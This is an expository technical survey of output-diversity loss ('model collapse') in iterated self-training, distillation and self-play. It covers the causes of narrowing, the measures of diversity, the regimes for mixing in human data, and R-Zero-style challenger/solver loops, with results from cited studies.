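# Techniques for preserving output diversity in iterated self-training and distillation

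## How repeated self-training narrows outputs, and how the narrowing is measured

Self-training is a method of improving a language model by training it on text it generated. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. In self-training, developers collect many outputs, usually discard some, and train the model to make the rest more probable. They then repeat the process with the new model. Each repetition is called a round, generation, or iteration. Developers use self-training because generating thousands of worked solutions with a model is faster and cheaper than having people write them.

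As a side effect of repeated self-training, a model's outputs tend to become less varied from one round to the next. A model that had several ways of solving an equation may come to rely on one. Researchers also use the term "model collapse" for the progressive loss of information about the original data when models train on model outputs, though definitions vary.

### The loop

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran a standard version of iterated self-training. They first trained a general-purpose model on reference solutions to a set of questions with known answers. In each round after that, the current model generated 50 answers to each question, and a program compared each final answer with the known one. Training on the correct answers produced the next model. Generating many outputs and keeping those that pass a test is called rejection sampling. In a variant, they paired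 each correct answer with an incorrect one and trained the model to prefer the correct one, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

Their loop continues training the previous round's model, so both the text and the model's weights (its numerical parameters) pass from round to round. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, instead had each round's model write 50,000 passages and then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Only text passes between rounds in that design, so any narrowing must have been passed on through the text. Results from one design may not hold in the other.

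Self-distillation is closely related to self-training. Developers train a model to match a copy of itself, often one with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The target can be either the text the copy generates or its full set of probabilities for the next token. With full probabilities, a token that has a 2% chance is included in the target at 2%, whereas ordinary self-training includes it only if it is sampled.

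Linguists study a similar chain in people. In iterated learning, one person learns a small language from examples, then produces examples for the next learner, who sees only part of the language and has to guess the rest. According to *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, this process alone generally makes languages simpler and more regular. The languages keep a richer structure when participants also have to use them to communicate. Guo and colleagues argue that a filter testing whether text conveys its content plays the same role in a self-training loop.

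### Three causes of narrowing

The narrowing caused by chance is the easiest to calculate. A categorical model is a list of possible outputs with a probability for each. Each round of self-training draws n outputs from the model and sets the new probabilities to the observed shares. The probability that two independent draws from the model differ is D = 1 − Σp², summed over the probabilities p of all outputs.

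Drawing two outputs from the refitted model is equivalent to picking twice from the n stored outputs. With probability 1/n, both picks land on the same stored output and cannot differ. Otherwise, they are separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability D. Each round therefore multiplies the expected value of D by (1 − 1/n), leaving a share of (1 − 1/n)^t after t rounds. After ten rounds, about 90% remains if n = 100 and about 35% if n = 10.

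Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, takes this formula from population genetics, where it describes the loss of gene variants in a finite population. The formula gives D a half-life of roughly 0.69n rounds. If Guo and colleagues' 50,000 passages counted as 50,000 independent draws, D would take about 35,000 rounds to halve. Chance alone barely changes D when samples are large, so a steep fall within five or ten rounds needs another explanation.

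Rare outputs are much more likely to be lost than common ones. Riis (2026) notes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that a word with frequency p is absent from a batch of M tokens with probability (1 − p)^M. A word that makes up one token in 50,000 therefore has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 50,000 tokens. Its expected frequency does not change, because gains in some runs balance losses in others. But once a categorical model has lost an output, the loop cannot restore it.

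Neural networks do not copy their samples exactly, so they can lose variety faster or more slowly than the formula predicts. When Gilestro ran small networks through the loop, two generators of text-like sequences lost variety more slowly because they spread some probability onto items that had never appeared in their training data. An image generator lost variety faster because it concentrated on its most common outputs, and it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds.

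Sampling settings also narrow outputs. Temperature, T, controls how sharply the model favours its likelier tokens. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.7, a choice between two tokens at 60% and 40% becomes roughly 64% and 36%, and the shift compounds if the model trains on the sharpened text in every round. Truncation discards the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, while top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings are common. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.75 with both kinds of truncation, so their loop sharpened the distribution in every round before any answer reached the checker.

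Selection is the remaining cause, and it operates even when the checker is perfect. Suppose a model uses method A in 60% of its attempts at a problem and method B in 40%, and that A gives the right answer 90% of the time and B 60%. A then accounts for 69% of the correct solutions. If each new model reproduces the share in the correct solutions it was trained on, the odds in favour of A grow by 50% each round, and after five rounds A accounts for 92% of attempts. This happens even though the checker accepts every correct solution that uses B. Reinforcement learning on checked answers can also narrow the range of correct solutions, partly because of the details of its update rule.

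Selection can also protect variety, depending on what it favors. In Riis's mathematical model, text that agents publish without any outside standard loses its longer-range structure, but a standard that rewards such structure preserves it. Guo and colleagues similarly found that, in 7-billion-parameter models, keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on comprehension tasks preserved the systematic link between sentence form and meaning, while keeping a random 70% did not.

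### Measures of diversity

Diversity can mean variety of wording (lexical), variety of meaning or strategy (semantic), or the rate at which extra attempts solve new problems (functional). The measures below cover different kinds, and some can rise while others fall on the same text.

**Entropy** measures how evenly probability is spread across outputs. Shannon entropy is −Σp log₂ p, in bits. Four equally likely outputs have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain output has zero. Shannon entropy is one of the Rényi entropies, which differ in how they weight common and rare outputs. The Rényi entropy at one end of the family is the logarithm of the number of distinct outputs, so rare outputs count as much as common ones. Collision entropy, −log₂ Σp², depends mostly on the common outputs.

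**KL divergence** compares two distributions. KL(P‖Q) is the sum over all outputs of P log₂(P/Q), and swapping P and Q changes the result. Suppose the original data are half A and half B, but the model now produces A 99% of the time. Forward KL, with the original distribution first, is 2.3 bits. Reverse KL, with the model first, is 0.9 bits. As B's share falls towards zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds one bit. Forward KL is therefore better at detecting lost outputs. Gilestro uses it for networks that give every output at least a small probability, because counting the surviving outputs understates how much such networks have narrowed. The penalties that keep a model close to a reference model during training usually use reverse KL.

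**Distinct n-grams** is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. It takes little compute, but it compares only words, so two paraphrases of one idea count as varied. It also depends on length, since longer texts contain more repetition.

**Embedding distance** is meant to measure how much outputs differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers, placing similar texts close together, and the usual score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 embedding-based measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences by diversity. The sets differed only in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. Average pairwise distance, the most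 popular measure, did so poorly that they advise against using it. The embedding model also matters, because the measures could not capture differences in meaning when they used a model trained to recognise style.

**The Vendi score** did better in that test, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 on the Wikipedia sets, though a measure called graph entropy reached 0.88. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines it as an effective number of dissimilar items. It is computed from a table of the similarity between every pair among n outputs. The table is divided by n, and the score is e raised to the Shannon entropy (with natural logarithms) of the resulting table's eigenvalues. The score is 1 if all the outputs are identical and n if they are completely dissimilar. For outputs that fall into two, four or eight equal and unrelated groups, it is 2, 4 or 8. Average dissimilarity over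 the same sets, counting each item's comparison with itself, is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so it changes little between sets that are already varied.

**Pass@1 and pass@k** capture functional diversity. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first but never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first model's score rises to 99.9%, while the second's stays at 50%. However, a high pass@k does not require varied solutions, because a model that reliably solves every problem by the same method also scores 100%.

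### When the measures disagree

A text might contain ten different words, one taking 55% of the positions and the other nine 5% each. If only five words remain after some rounds of self-training, each at 20%, the vocabulary has halved, but collision entropy has risen from 1.6 to 2.3 bits because no single word dominates any more.

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, compared GPT-2, a small English language model, with the same model after nine rounds of training on its own text. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24% fewer different words than the original, but its collision entropy, which is higher when two randomly drawn words are less likely to match, rose by 0.91 bits. Most of the rise came from function words becoming less frequent. The higher entropy did not mean the model had improved, since its perplexity on a held-out novel (a measure of how badly it predicts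 the text) had risen to 3.8 times the original's. In samples of 1,000 words or fewer, however, the final model appeared to have the larger vocabulary.

Diversity scores also don't measure whether the text makes sense. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) ran eight small models through three rounds and found that three became incoherent while the share of unique four-word sequences stayed high. Random words would score well on that measure. A diversity figure needs to be reported with the text length and a separate measure of quality.

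### Why narrowing matters for further training

In a self-training loop, a model can learn only from what it generates. If it has a 5% chance of producing a particular correct solution on each attempt, the solution has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in a round of 50 attempts. If narrowing has cut the chance per attempt to 0.5%, that probability falls to 22%, and in most rounds the solution contributes nothing to training.

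Accuracy can rise while outputs narrow. Wu and colleagues ran up to five rounds of self-training with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on commonsense questions, two sets of maths problems and a set of programming tasks. Pass@1 generally rose, though the gains tended to level off or reverse slightly after four or five rounds. Mistral-7B, trained with alternating rounds of ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, went from about 62% to 73% on grade-school maths. In 50 samples per problem from Mistral-7B, distinct n-grams, embedding distance and the share of distinct equations all fell over the rounds, among both correct and incorrect answers. Embedding distance is the weakest of the three measures, given what Su and colleagues found, but the other two do not depend on it.

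Wu and colleagues also collected the problems that later models solved but the first-round model had missed. The first-round model solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts, so most of the gain came from selecting answers the model could already produce.

Wu and colleagues also tested models trained on grade-school maths on harder algebra, where the results were less uniform. Accuracy fell under repeated fine-tuning and under the alternating method. It rose under repeated DPO, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. A 70-billion-parameter model improved on the harder test even though it became less diverse over the rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest that lost diversity may be what limits generalisation. Diversity and generalisation did fall together in some of their settings, but it would be stronger evidence if restoring diversity also restored generalisation.

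Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, saw a similar levelling-off in the newer Gemma 3 4B, which judged its own answers to logic puzzles without access to the solutions. In their best three-round run, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, but only to 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third. Using the true solutions instead of the model's own verdicts in the third round raised pass@1 to 52.6%. They conclude that training on self-judged answers may bring out abilities a model already has, but does not reliably teach it to solve much harder problems. This fits what Wu and colleagues found, though accuracy figures alone cannot show whether the answers also became less varied.

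### What to ask of a technique

Testing a remedy for narrowing over too few rounds can give misleading results. A loss of 2% per round leaves 94% of the original variety after three rounds, a drop that is easy to mistake for noise, but only 36% after fifty. Trends can also reverse. In the unfiltered runs of Guo and colleagues, the score for systematic links between form and meaning rose to a peak of 0.47 at round three and then fell to 0.31 by round ten, so an experiment that ended at round three would have shown only the improvement.

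Whether a model is judged to have collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, ranging from any rise in error to the loss of rare data. They describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use the word only for error that grows without bound, took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

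A fair test compares a technique with the same training loop without it, and that baseline loop has to work properly. Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three rounds and saw the share of unique four-word sequences drop from 0.98 to 0.15. The cause was a random seed, the number that fixes a sampler's random draws. Their software gave every request in a batch the same draws and repeated them in each round, so the phrases selected in one round became more likely through training and were selected even more often in the next. With a new seed each round, the share ended at 0.95. Any technique that happened to disturb the repeated draws would have appeared to prevent model collapse.

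Finally, a technique may lower accuracy, need more computing, require human-written text, or weaken alignment, meaning that the model follows its developers' intentions less reliably. Even the plain loop takes a lot of computing. Sampling fifty answers to each of the 7,500 training questions in the grade-school maths set takes 375,000 generations per round, and a technique that needs twice as many samples to preserve rare answers doubles that.

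## Keeping human text in the training data of each round

Mixing human text into every round is the most direct remedy for narrowing, because it can bring back outputs that a self-training loop has lost by chance. How well this works depends on the amount of human text and whether it is new each round or reused.

### Four data regimes

In the replace setup, each model trains only on the previous model's outputs, so the human share of the training data drops to zero as soon as self-training begins. Wu and colleagues' checked-answer loop works this way.

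Under the accumulate strategy, developers keep all the human and synthetic text from earlier rounds. If each round adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, the human share after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), which is half after one round and a tenth after nine. The share tends to zero even though no human text is deleted.

Developers can also keep the original human data and add only the latest model's outputs, which holds the human share constant but trains every model on the same human texts. Collecting new human text for each round also keeps the share constant, but gives each model information about human writing that was not available to earlier models.

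Early results on these regimes date from 2023 and 2024. Shumailov and colleagues studied the replace regime by repeatedly fitting a Gaussian (a bell curve) to samples from the previous fit, and proved that the fitted variance shrinks to zero while the mean drifts away from its original value. They also trained OPT-125M, a small language model, on its own text. As Schaeffer and colleagues read the results, its perplexity rose at first and then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's.

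Gerstgrasser and colleagues used linear regression to compare replacing the earlier data with new synthetic data each round and accumulating all of it, including the original real data. Test error grew in proportion to the number of rounds under replacement but stayed below a fixed limit under accumulation. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the second result requires each round to supply more samples than the model has dimensions to fit. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that both results hold with probability one, not just on average.

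Bertrand and colleagues showed that training on the original data plus the latest outputs is stable if the first model is already close to the true data distribution and the share of human data is large enough. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also object that the proof assumes each model starts from its predecessor's weights, which developers of frontier models do not do in pre-training. Self-training loops often do start from the previous model's weights, so the objection matters less here.

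Nearly all of this work measures test loss or the error in estimated parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no result connecting other notions of collapse, such as loss of variety, to the choice of data regime.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose human data follow a normal distribution, and a "model" is an estimate of its mean and variance. The variance represents diversity. The first model is fitted to 100 human samples. Each later round adds 100 synthetic samples and, in the regimes that collect them, 100 new human samples. Each model weights all its training samples equally. The table gives the expected squared error of the mean, scaled so that the first model's error is 1.

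| Regime | Human share after 100 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0% | 101 |
| Accumulate | 1% | 1.6 |
| Original human data plus latest outputs | 50% | 1.3 |
| New human data plus latest outputs | 50% | 0.67 |
| New human data, everything kept | 50% | 0.03 |

Under replace, every refit adds a sampling error as large as the first, so the total after 100 refits is 101 times the first error. Under accumulate, the batch from round t is only 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so it adds 1/(t + 1)² times the first error. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first error, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

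The variance behaves differently from the mean. Under replace, the average variance over many runs stays constant, but only because it grows greatly in a few runs while shrinking in most. A typical run keeps about 36% of the original variance after 100 rounds. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that, under accumulate, the average variance never falls by more than 2/n of its true value, where n is the number of human samples at the start. Here that limit is 2%, so accumulation almost stops the loss of variety by chance in this setting. But the example uses a bell curve, which has no rare phrases or alternative solution methods to lose, and it leaves out the narrowing caused by sampling settings and selection.

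In the last row, a model trained on the 10,100 human samples alone would have an error of 0.01, a third of its error with the synthetic samples included. If the only goal is to reproduce human data, and all the human data can be kept, adding synthetic samples only makes the model less accurate.

### How much weight to give human data

Synthetic data can help when old human data has to go. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, study this case, and give privacy law as one reason it arises: California's, for instance, lets users limit how long a platform retains their personal information. Each round has n new human samples and m synthetic samples from the previous model, and all earlier data are gone. Human data get a total weight of w in training and synthetic data get 1 − w. With k = n/m, the error of the mean after many rounds, again relative to the first model's,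 is

C = [w² + (1 − w)²k] / (2w − w²).

The best constant weight is w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, and the error at that weight also equals w*. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, w* is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. This error is only slightly lower than the 0.67 in the table, which comes from pooling the two evenly.

The gain is larger when synthetic data dominate. With ten synthetic samples for each human one, plain pooling gives human data 9% of the weight and leaves an error of 0.52. Raising that weight to the optimal 27% reduces the error to 0.27. For large samples, the same weight also minimizes the error in the variance. If the human weight is roughly 1/m or less, that error grows without limit. He et al. extend the formula to logistic regression and related models, but not to neural networks.

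Weighting requires knowing which samples humans wrote. That is easy in a deliberate self-training loop, where developers know which samples their model generated, but hard for text scraped from the web.

### When the human share vanishes

Turgeman and Tirer's main result covers the case where nobody can tell human samples from model-generated ones. They assume that human data follow a Gaussian distribution, that each new sample comes from either that distribution or the current model, and that each new model is fitted to the whole pool of samples accumulated so far. For each round, let h be the expected fraction of human samples in the new batch, b the size of the batch, and N the size of the pool after the batch is added. The estimates approach the true values if and only if the sum of h × b/N over all rounds is infinite.

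Each term is the share of the pool made up of newly arrived human data. Any constant human share of each batch passes the test, however small. With batches of equal size, b/N shrinks like 1/t, so a human share that declines like 1/ln t also passes, while one that declines like 1/√t fails. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the errors kept falling when the share declined like 1/ln t and levelled off above zero when it declined like 1/√t.

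Plain accumulation adds no new human data, so every term in the test is zero and the method fails. Its error stays bounded but never goes away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count bounded error as avoiding collapse, but it fails Turgeman and Tirer's standard, which requires the model to recover the true distribution.

Passing the test guarantees little about the error after any realistic number of rounds. When the human share h is constant and below one half, the squared error of the mean shrinks like N^(−2h). Halving the error takes 32 times as much data at a human share of 10%, and about 10^15 times as much at 1%. At 10%, the error in the simulated set-up rises by a quarter before it starts to fall.

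Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, find the same dependence on the human share for a much wider class of models. They assume the model would converge at some rate on purely human data and that the distance between distributions is convex. The error then shrinks at that rate or at a rate set by the human share, whichever is slower. KL divergence and likelihood, the usual training objectives for language models, do not directly satisfy the assumptions.

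No estimator can fully make up for missing labels that show which samples are human. In *Model non-collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025) derived the best accuracy any method could reach when estimating the unknown probabilities of a list of outcomes, even if it knows the human share, h. As h declines towards zero, a batch of n unlabelled samples is typically as useful as about nh² labelled human samples, up to a constant factor, although it contains nh of them. For example, a million samples with a human share of 1% contain 10,000 human ones, but without labels they are only as useful as roughly 100. Recording where each text came from is a small burden compared with that loss. If the human share stays above a fixed floor, missing labels reduce the effective number of human samples by only a constant factor.

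### Does a small synthetic share do harm?

"Strong Model Collapse", by Dohmatob and colleagues, seems to contradict this. It reports that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data", unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero.

Suppose a fixed source of synthetic data supplies 10% of the training data, and its mean is wrong by an amount d. As the dataset grows, the error in the fitted mean approaches 0.1d, so past some point collecting more data of the same mix stops helping. With purely human data, the error would approach zero.

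Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the dispute depends on the definition of collapse and on the data regime. An error of 0.1d counts as collapse if the term covers any shortfall against purely human data, but not if it means error that grows without bound. They point to the accumulation results, where error stays bounded even as the human share goes to zero. They also consider the replace setting a poor model of the web, because existing web data isn't deleted after a model is trained. That is a fair point about pre-training, but many self-training loops discard their old data every round.

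The result also depends on whether the source of the synthetic data stays wrong. In the example, a second model trained on 90% new human data and 10% output from the first would be off by only 0.01d, and a third by 0.001d. This shrinking error is roughly why a steady supply of human data leads to convergence in the theorems above. Kanabar and Gastpar find that the relation between data and accuracy keeps its usual form when the human share stays above a fixed minimum, but changes when the share shrinks to zero. They accept that this change counts as collapse in the scaling-law sense. The strong claim therefore seems right for a fixed flawed source or a disappearing human share, but too pessimistic for a loop that keeps taking in new human text.

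Schaeffer and colleagues do expect models to lose rare data and some of the distinct clusters in human data, but they say it is unclear how much will be lost and how fast.

### Why accumulation cannot bring improvement

Developers who train a model on its own outputs to improve it need more than bounded error. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, argue that accumulation cannot provide more, because text generated by a model trained on the original dataset carries no information about human writing that was not already in that dataset. They prove that for any estimate based on such text, with a convex loss, some estimate based on the original data alone is at least as good. This holds even when the original data stay in the pool, since reusing them adds no new information.

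New human data can improve later models, but only if the batches grow. If every round uses a batch of the same size and discards the previous one, later models never beat the first on average, even when part of each batch is new human data. If the batches grow and the share of human data stays above some minimum, the error goes to zero.

Bakshi and Chakraborty tested keeping human text in the training data of a GPT-2-style model, starting from 1,000 film plots from Wikipedia. Perplexity on held-out plots rose sharply when the model trained only on synthetic plots. When data accumulated across rounds, perplexity neither improved nor got much worse. Two other runs added new human plots each round, and perplexity improved in one and stayed roughly level in the other. The paper gives the human share in one of these mixes as both 25% and 75%, so we can't tell from these runs how much new human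 text is enough.

The theorem applies only when the original dataset is the loop's sole source of information about the target. A program that checks answers provides further information about which ones are right, so a self-training loop with a checker can improve without new human text, but this improvement does not guarantee that its outputs stay varied.

### Larger models trained without human text

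Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran the plain self-training loop on OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated one billion tokens, either with no prompt or from a snippet of 3 or 64 tokens of its pre-training text, and then continued training on that output. Each round started from the previous round's weights, and no human text was added beyond the snippets.

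Average scores on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger. Perplexity on the pre-training text rose by 5% to 9%. These losses are small for three billion tokens of unfiltered output, but they appeared in all six runs. In a one-round test, generating three times as much text and keeping only the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity did not raise scores above the starting model's.

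Diversity also fell, with the average embedding distance between generated texts dropping by 10% to 20% over the three rounds for the smaller model and by 2% to 15% for the larger. These drops did not correspond to the losses in accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter run that started from 64-token snippets lost the most diversity but the least accuracy on the benchmarks. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that falling quality is more likely than falling diversity to have caused the lower scores. When GPT-4o compared samples of the smaller model's unprompted text with pre-training text, it preferred the model's text 11% of the time after one round and 1% after three. But Su and colleagues advise against using average embedding distance to measure diversity, so this comparison could have missed a real link between diversity and accuracy.

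As a control, the original models were trained on a billion tokens from the OLMo-2 training corpora instead of on their own text. The smaller model gained between 0.7 and 6.4 points, depending on the corpus. The larger one stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score, whereas it lost 0.8 after a round on its own text. This shows that the training procedure did not cause the damage. No run mixed human text with the models' own text, so the results don't establish how much human text would have prevented the damage.

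### Language-model tests of output diversity

Two groups mixed human and model-generated text and measured variety directly. One group, Wang and colleagues, fine-tuned a GPT model of 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text per round. The human share was 0%, 10% or 100%, with new human text each round. Without human text, the share of distinct words and short word sequences fell almost to zero. With 10% human text, or roughly 100,000 tokens per round, most of that variety survived, the entropy of the output stayed close to that of the all-human run, and perplexity on held-out text kept improving.

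*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers added new human posts and model-written posts to a growing pool, then trained a fresh model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 4,000 posts from it. On a set of tweets, semantic diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added posts were synthetic. It fell further at an eighth and a quarter, and the decline levelled off when about half were synthetic. A loop with a 10% human share would be well past the point where diversity on the tweets stopped falling.

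The two studies differ in their text, their measures and whether weights carried over, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A little human text may be enough to preserve a model's vocabulary but not its range of topics. Kovač and colleagues' result is the weaker evidence on this point because they used average embedding distance. They also found that the source of the text made a large difference. Variety fell much more with one set of Reddit posts than with another, and with Wikipedia the biggest drops came at intermediate shares of synthetic text.

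A three-round test would be of little use for measuring how human text affects vocabulary. Once Liu and Han had fixed their seeding fault by giving each request its own seed, all seven affected models still had at least 98% of their four-word sequences unique after three rounds without human text, so there was almost no narrowing for human text to prevent. They also found signs of the same fault in the released data of a published experiment on Gemma-2-27B. Because Wang and colleagues ran 50 rounds, their results are more informative than their small model might suggest.

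### The price in human data and accuracy

At the scale of Nakamura and colleagues' runs, a 10% human share would be around 100 million tokens of new human text per round. Keeping losses as low as Kovač and colleagues did on tweets would take fifteen human posts for every synthetic one, so little of the training would be self-training.

Old human text is much cheaper to obtain than new human text, and it prevents most of the runaway error. In the Gaussian example, keeping the original samples cut the error after 100 rounds from 101 to below 2. Leading laboratories already hold large stores of text from before AI output was common. However, old text cannot supply anything the first dataset missed, including rare kinds of writing.

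The human text probably also has to match the task. Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, and looked at which features of the human data predicted losses in each kind of output. Only three of the 21 significant effects crossed from one kind of text to another. Human-written encyclopedia articles may therefore do little to preserve the variety of a model's maths solutions.

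The least certain effect of mixing in human text is its effect on the gains from self-training. The theory in this area counts any distance from human data as error, so when a model moves away from its human examples by learning to solve problems they never taught it, that improvement also counts as error. Mixing human solutions back in should restore methods that the model has stopped using, but it could also lower accuracy towards its starting level. None of the mixing experiments above used an answer checker or tracked pass@1 and pass@k, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose.

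## Self-play in which a model writes its own problems

In the loops described so far, people supplied the questions or the text that the first model learned from. In this form of self-play, a model also writes the problems it trains on, so developers don't need a question set. However, the problems can then lose diversity as well as the answers. If the problems become too similar, the model practises fewer skills, even if its answers to each problem are varied.

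### The R-Zero loop

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training loop for maths that much of the later work builds on. The loop starts with two copies of one base model: a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The copies train in turn, without any human-written problems or answers.

In the challenger's turn, the solver answers each new problem ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger's reward is

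r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for repetition. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, eight earn 0.4, and ten earn nothing. The idea is that a solver learns most from problems it gets right about half the time, because its results vary most there. But p measures agreement, not correctness, since the loop has no answer key.

In the solver's turn, the challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the loop keeps those for which three to seven of ten answers agree. The solver receives a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Both copies are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several outputs and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

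Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, by 6.5 points on seven maths benchmarks, but the fourth lowered it. Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds in *R-Diverse*, and the average peaked at 49.1 before falling to 42.9, close to the untrained model's 42.6.

Wrong answers in the training data could explain some of the decline. GPT-4o judged the majority answer correct for 79% of the problems in the first round and 63% in the third. But Huang and colleagues doubt that these errors explain the whole decline. In a separate check, a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suggest that a loss of diversity may also contribute.

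### How the problems become alike

If the challenger finds a type of problem that reliably splits the solver's answers, it can earn the same reward by writing the problem again with new numbers, so training makes that type more probable. R-Zero's repetition penalty is meant to prevent this. It groups the problems in a batch by BLEU, a score for shared word sequences, and subtracts the group's share of the batch from each member's reward. Removing the penalty lowers the maths average from 49.1 to 45.8.

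However, BLEU compares only the words of problems, not the methods needed to solve them. One problem might ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and another might change the divisors to 5, 7 and 11, but both need the same method. Likewise, a story about painting houses can be a standard counting problem in different words.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, used GPT-5.6-Sol to group 200 problems from R-Zero's fifth round by their mathematical structure. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample, and grouping by BLEU split the largest type into 22 groups. Such splitting almost cancels the penalty. If a type fills 30% of a batch, each of its problems loses 0.30 when they form one group, but about 0.014 when they form 22 equal groups.

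The penalty also covers only the current batch, so the challenger can repeat problems from earlier rounds without penalty. Li, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new problem duplicated any of the three nearest earlier problems. Over the R-Zero run, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. These levels are probably too high, because they instructed GPT-4o to count any shared technique as duplication and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Part of the rise may come from having more earlier problems to match as the run went on.

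### The early collapse

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) measured the problems after each of five R-Zero rounds, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the functional collapse happened between rounds 1 and 2.

"Functional" here refers to how much a model can learn from the problems, not to pass@k. Epiplexity measures this by training a fresh copy of the base model on the problems and comparing its prediction error on each one before and after training. A large gap means that the problems contain patterns worth learning. Epiplexity settled by round 2, as did the Vendi score and the entropy of the challenger's token choices. Average solver agreement on the problems rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger. The loop discards problems with agreement above 0.7 as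 too easy.

Meanwhile, Self-BLEU and the novelty rate stayed flat through all five rounds. Self-BLEU tracks word overlap between problems, and the novelty rate is the share of problems that lie far from all those of earlier rounds in an embedding space. A developer may therefore still miss the collapse when measuring meaning instead of wording.

For the larger model, the problems from round 1 had a Vendi score of 40.0, or about 40 effective types. Pooling all five rounds raised the score only to 42.2, so the four later rounds added about two types. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a 2026 paper that also applied epiplexity to self-play, attributes stalled progress to this kind of failure and argues that a loop must keep adding information the model can learn. A developer who waits to intervene until scores fall in round 4 is acting two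 rounds after most of the variety has gone.

### Human examples and source documents

Human material can steer what the challenger writes as well as restore lost outputs. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called R-Few, which uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a dataset of 232,000 problems collected from the web. These samples contain about 2,300 and 11,600 problems with answers, respectively.

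Each time the challenger writes a problem, its prompt contains zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. With zero examples, the challenger works as in R-Zero, so it can still move away from the human topics. The solver trains on human-written and model-written problems that it solves 30% to 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human-written ones. Yu and colleagues briefly fine-tune the challenger beforehand because the base model sometimes ignored formatting instructions in long prompts.

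Training ran for about ten rounds, each with five challenger updates and ten solver updates. The table gives average scores on nine maths and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

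With 5% of the human data, the larger model slightly outscored General-Reasoner, which had trained on all of it. The smaller model remained 3.6 points behind.

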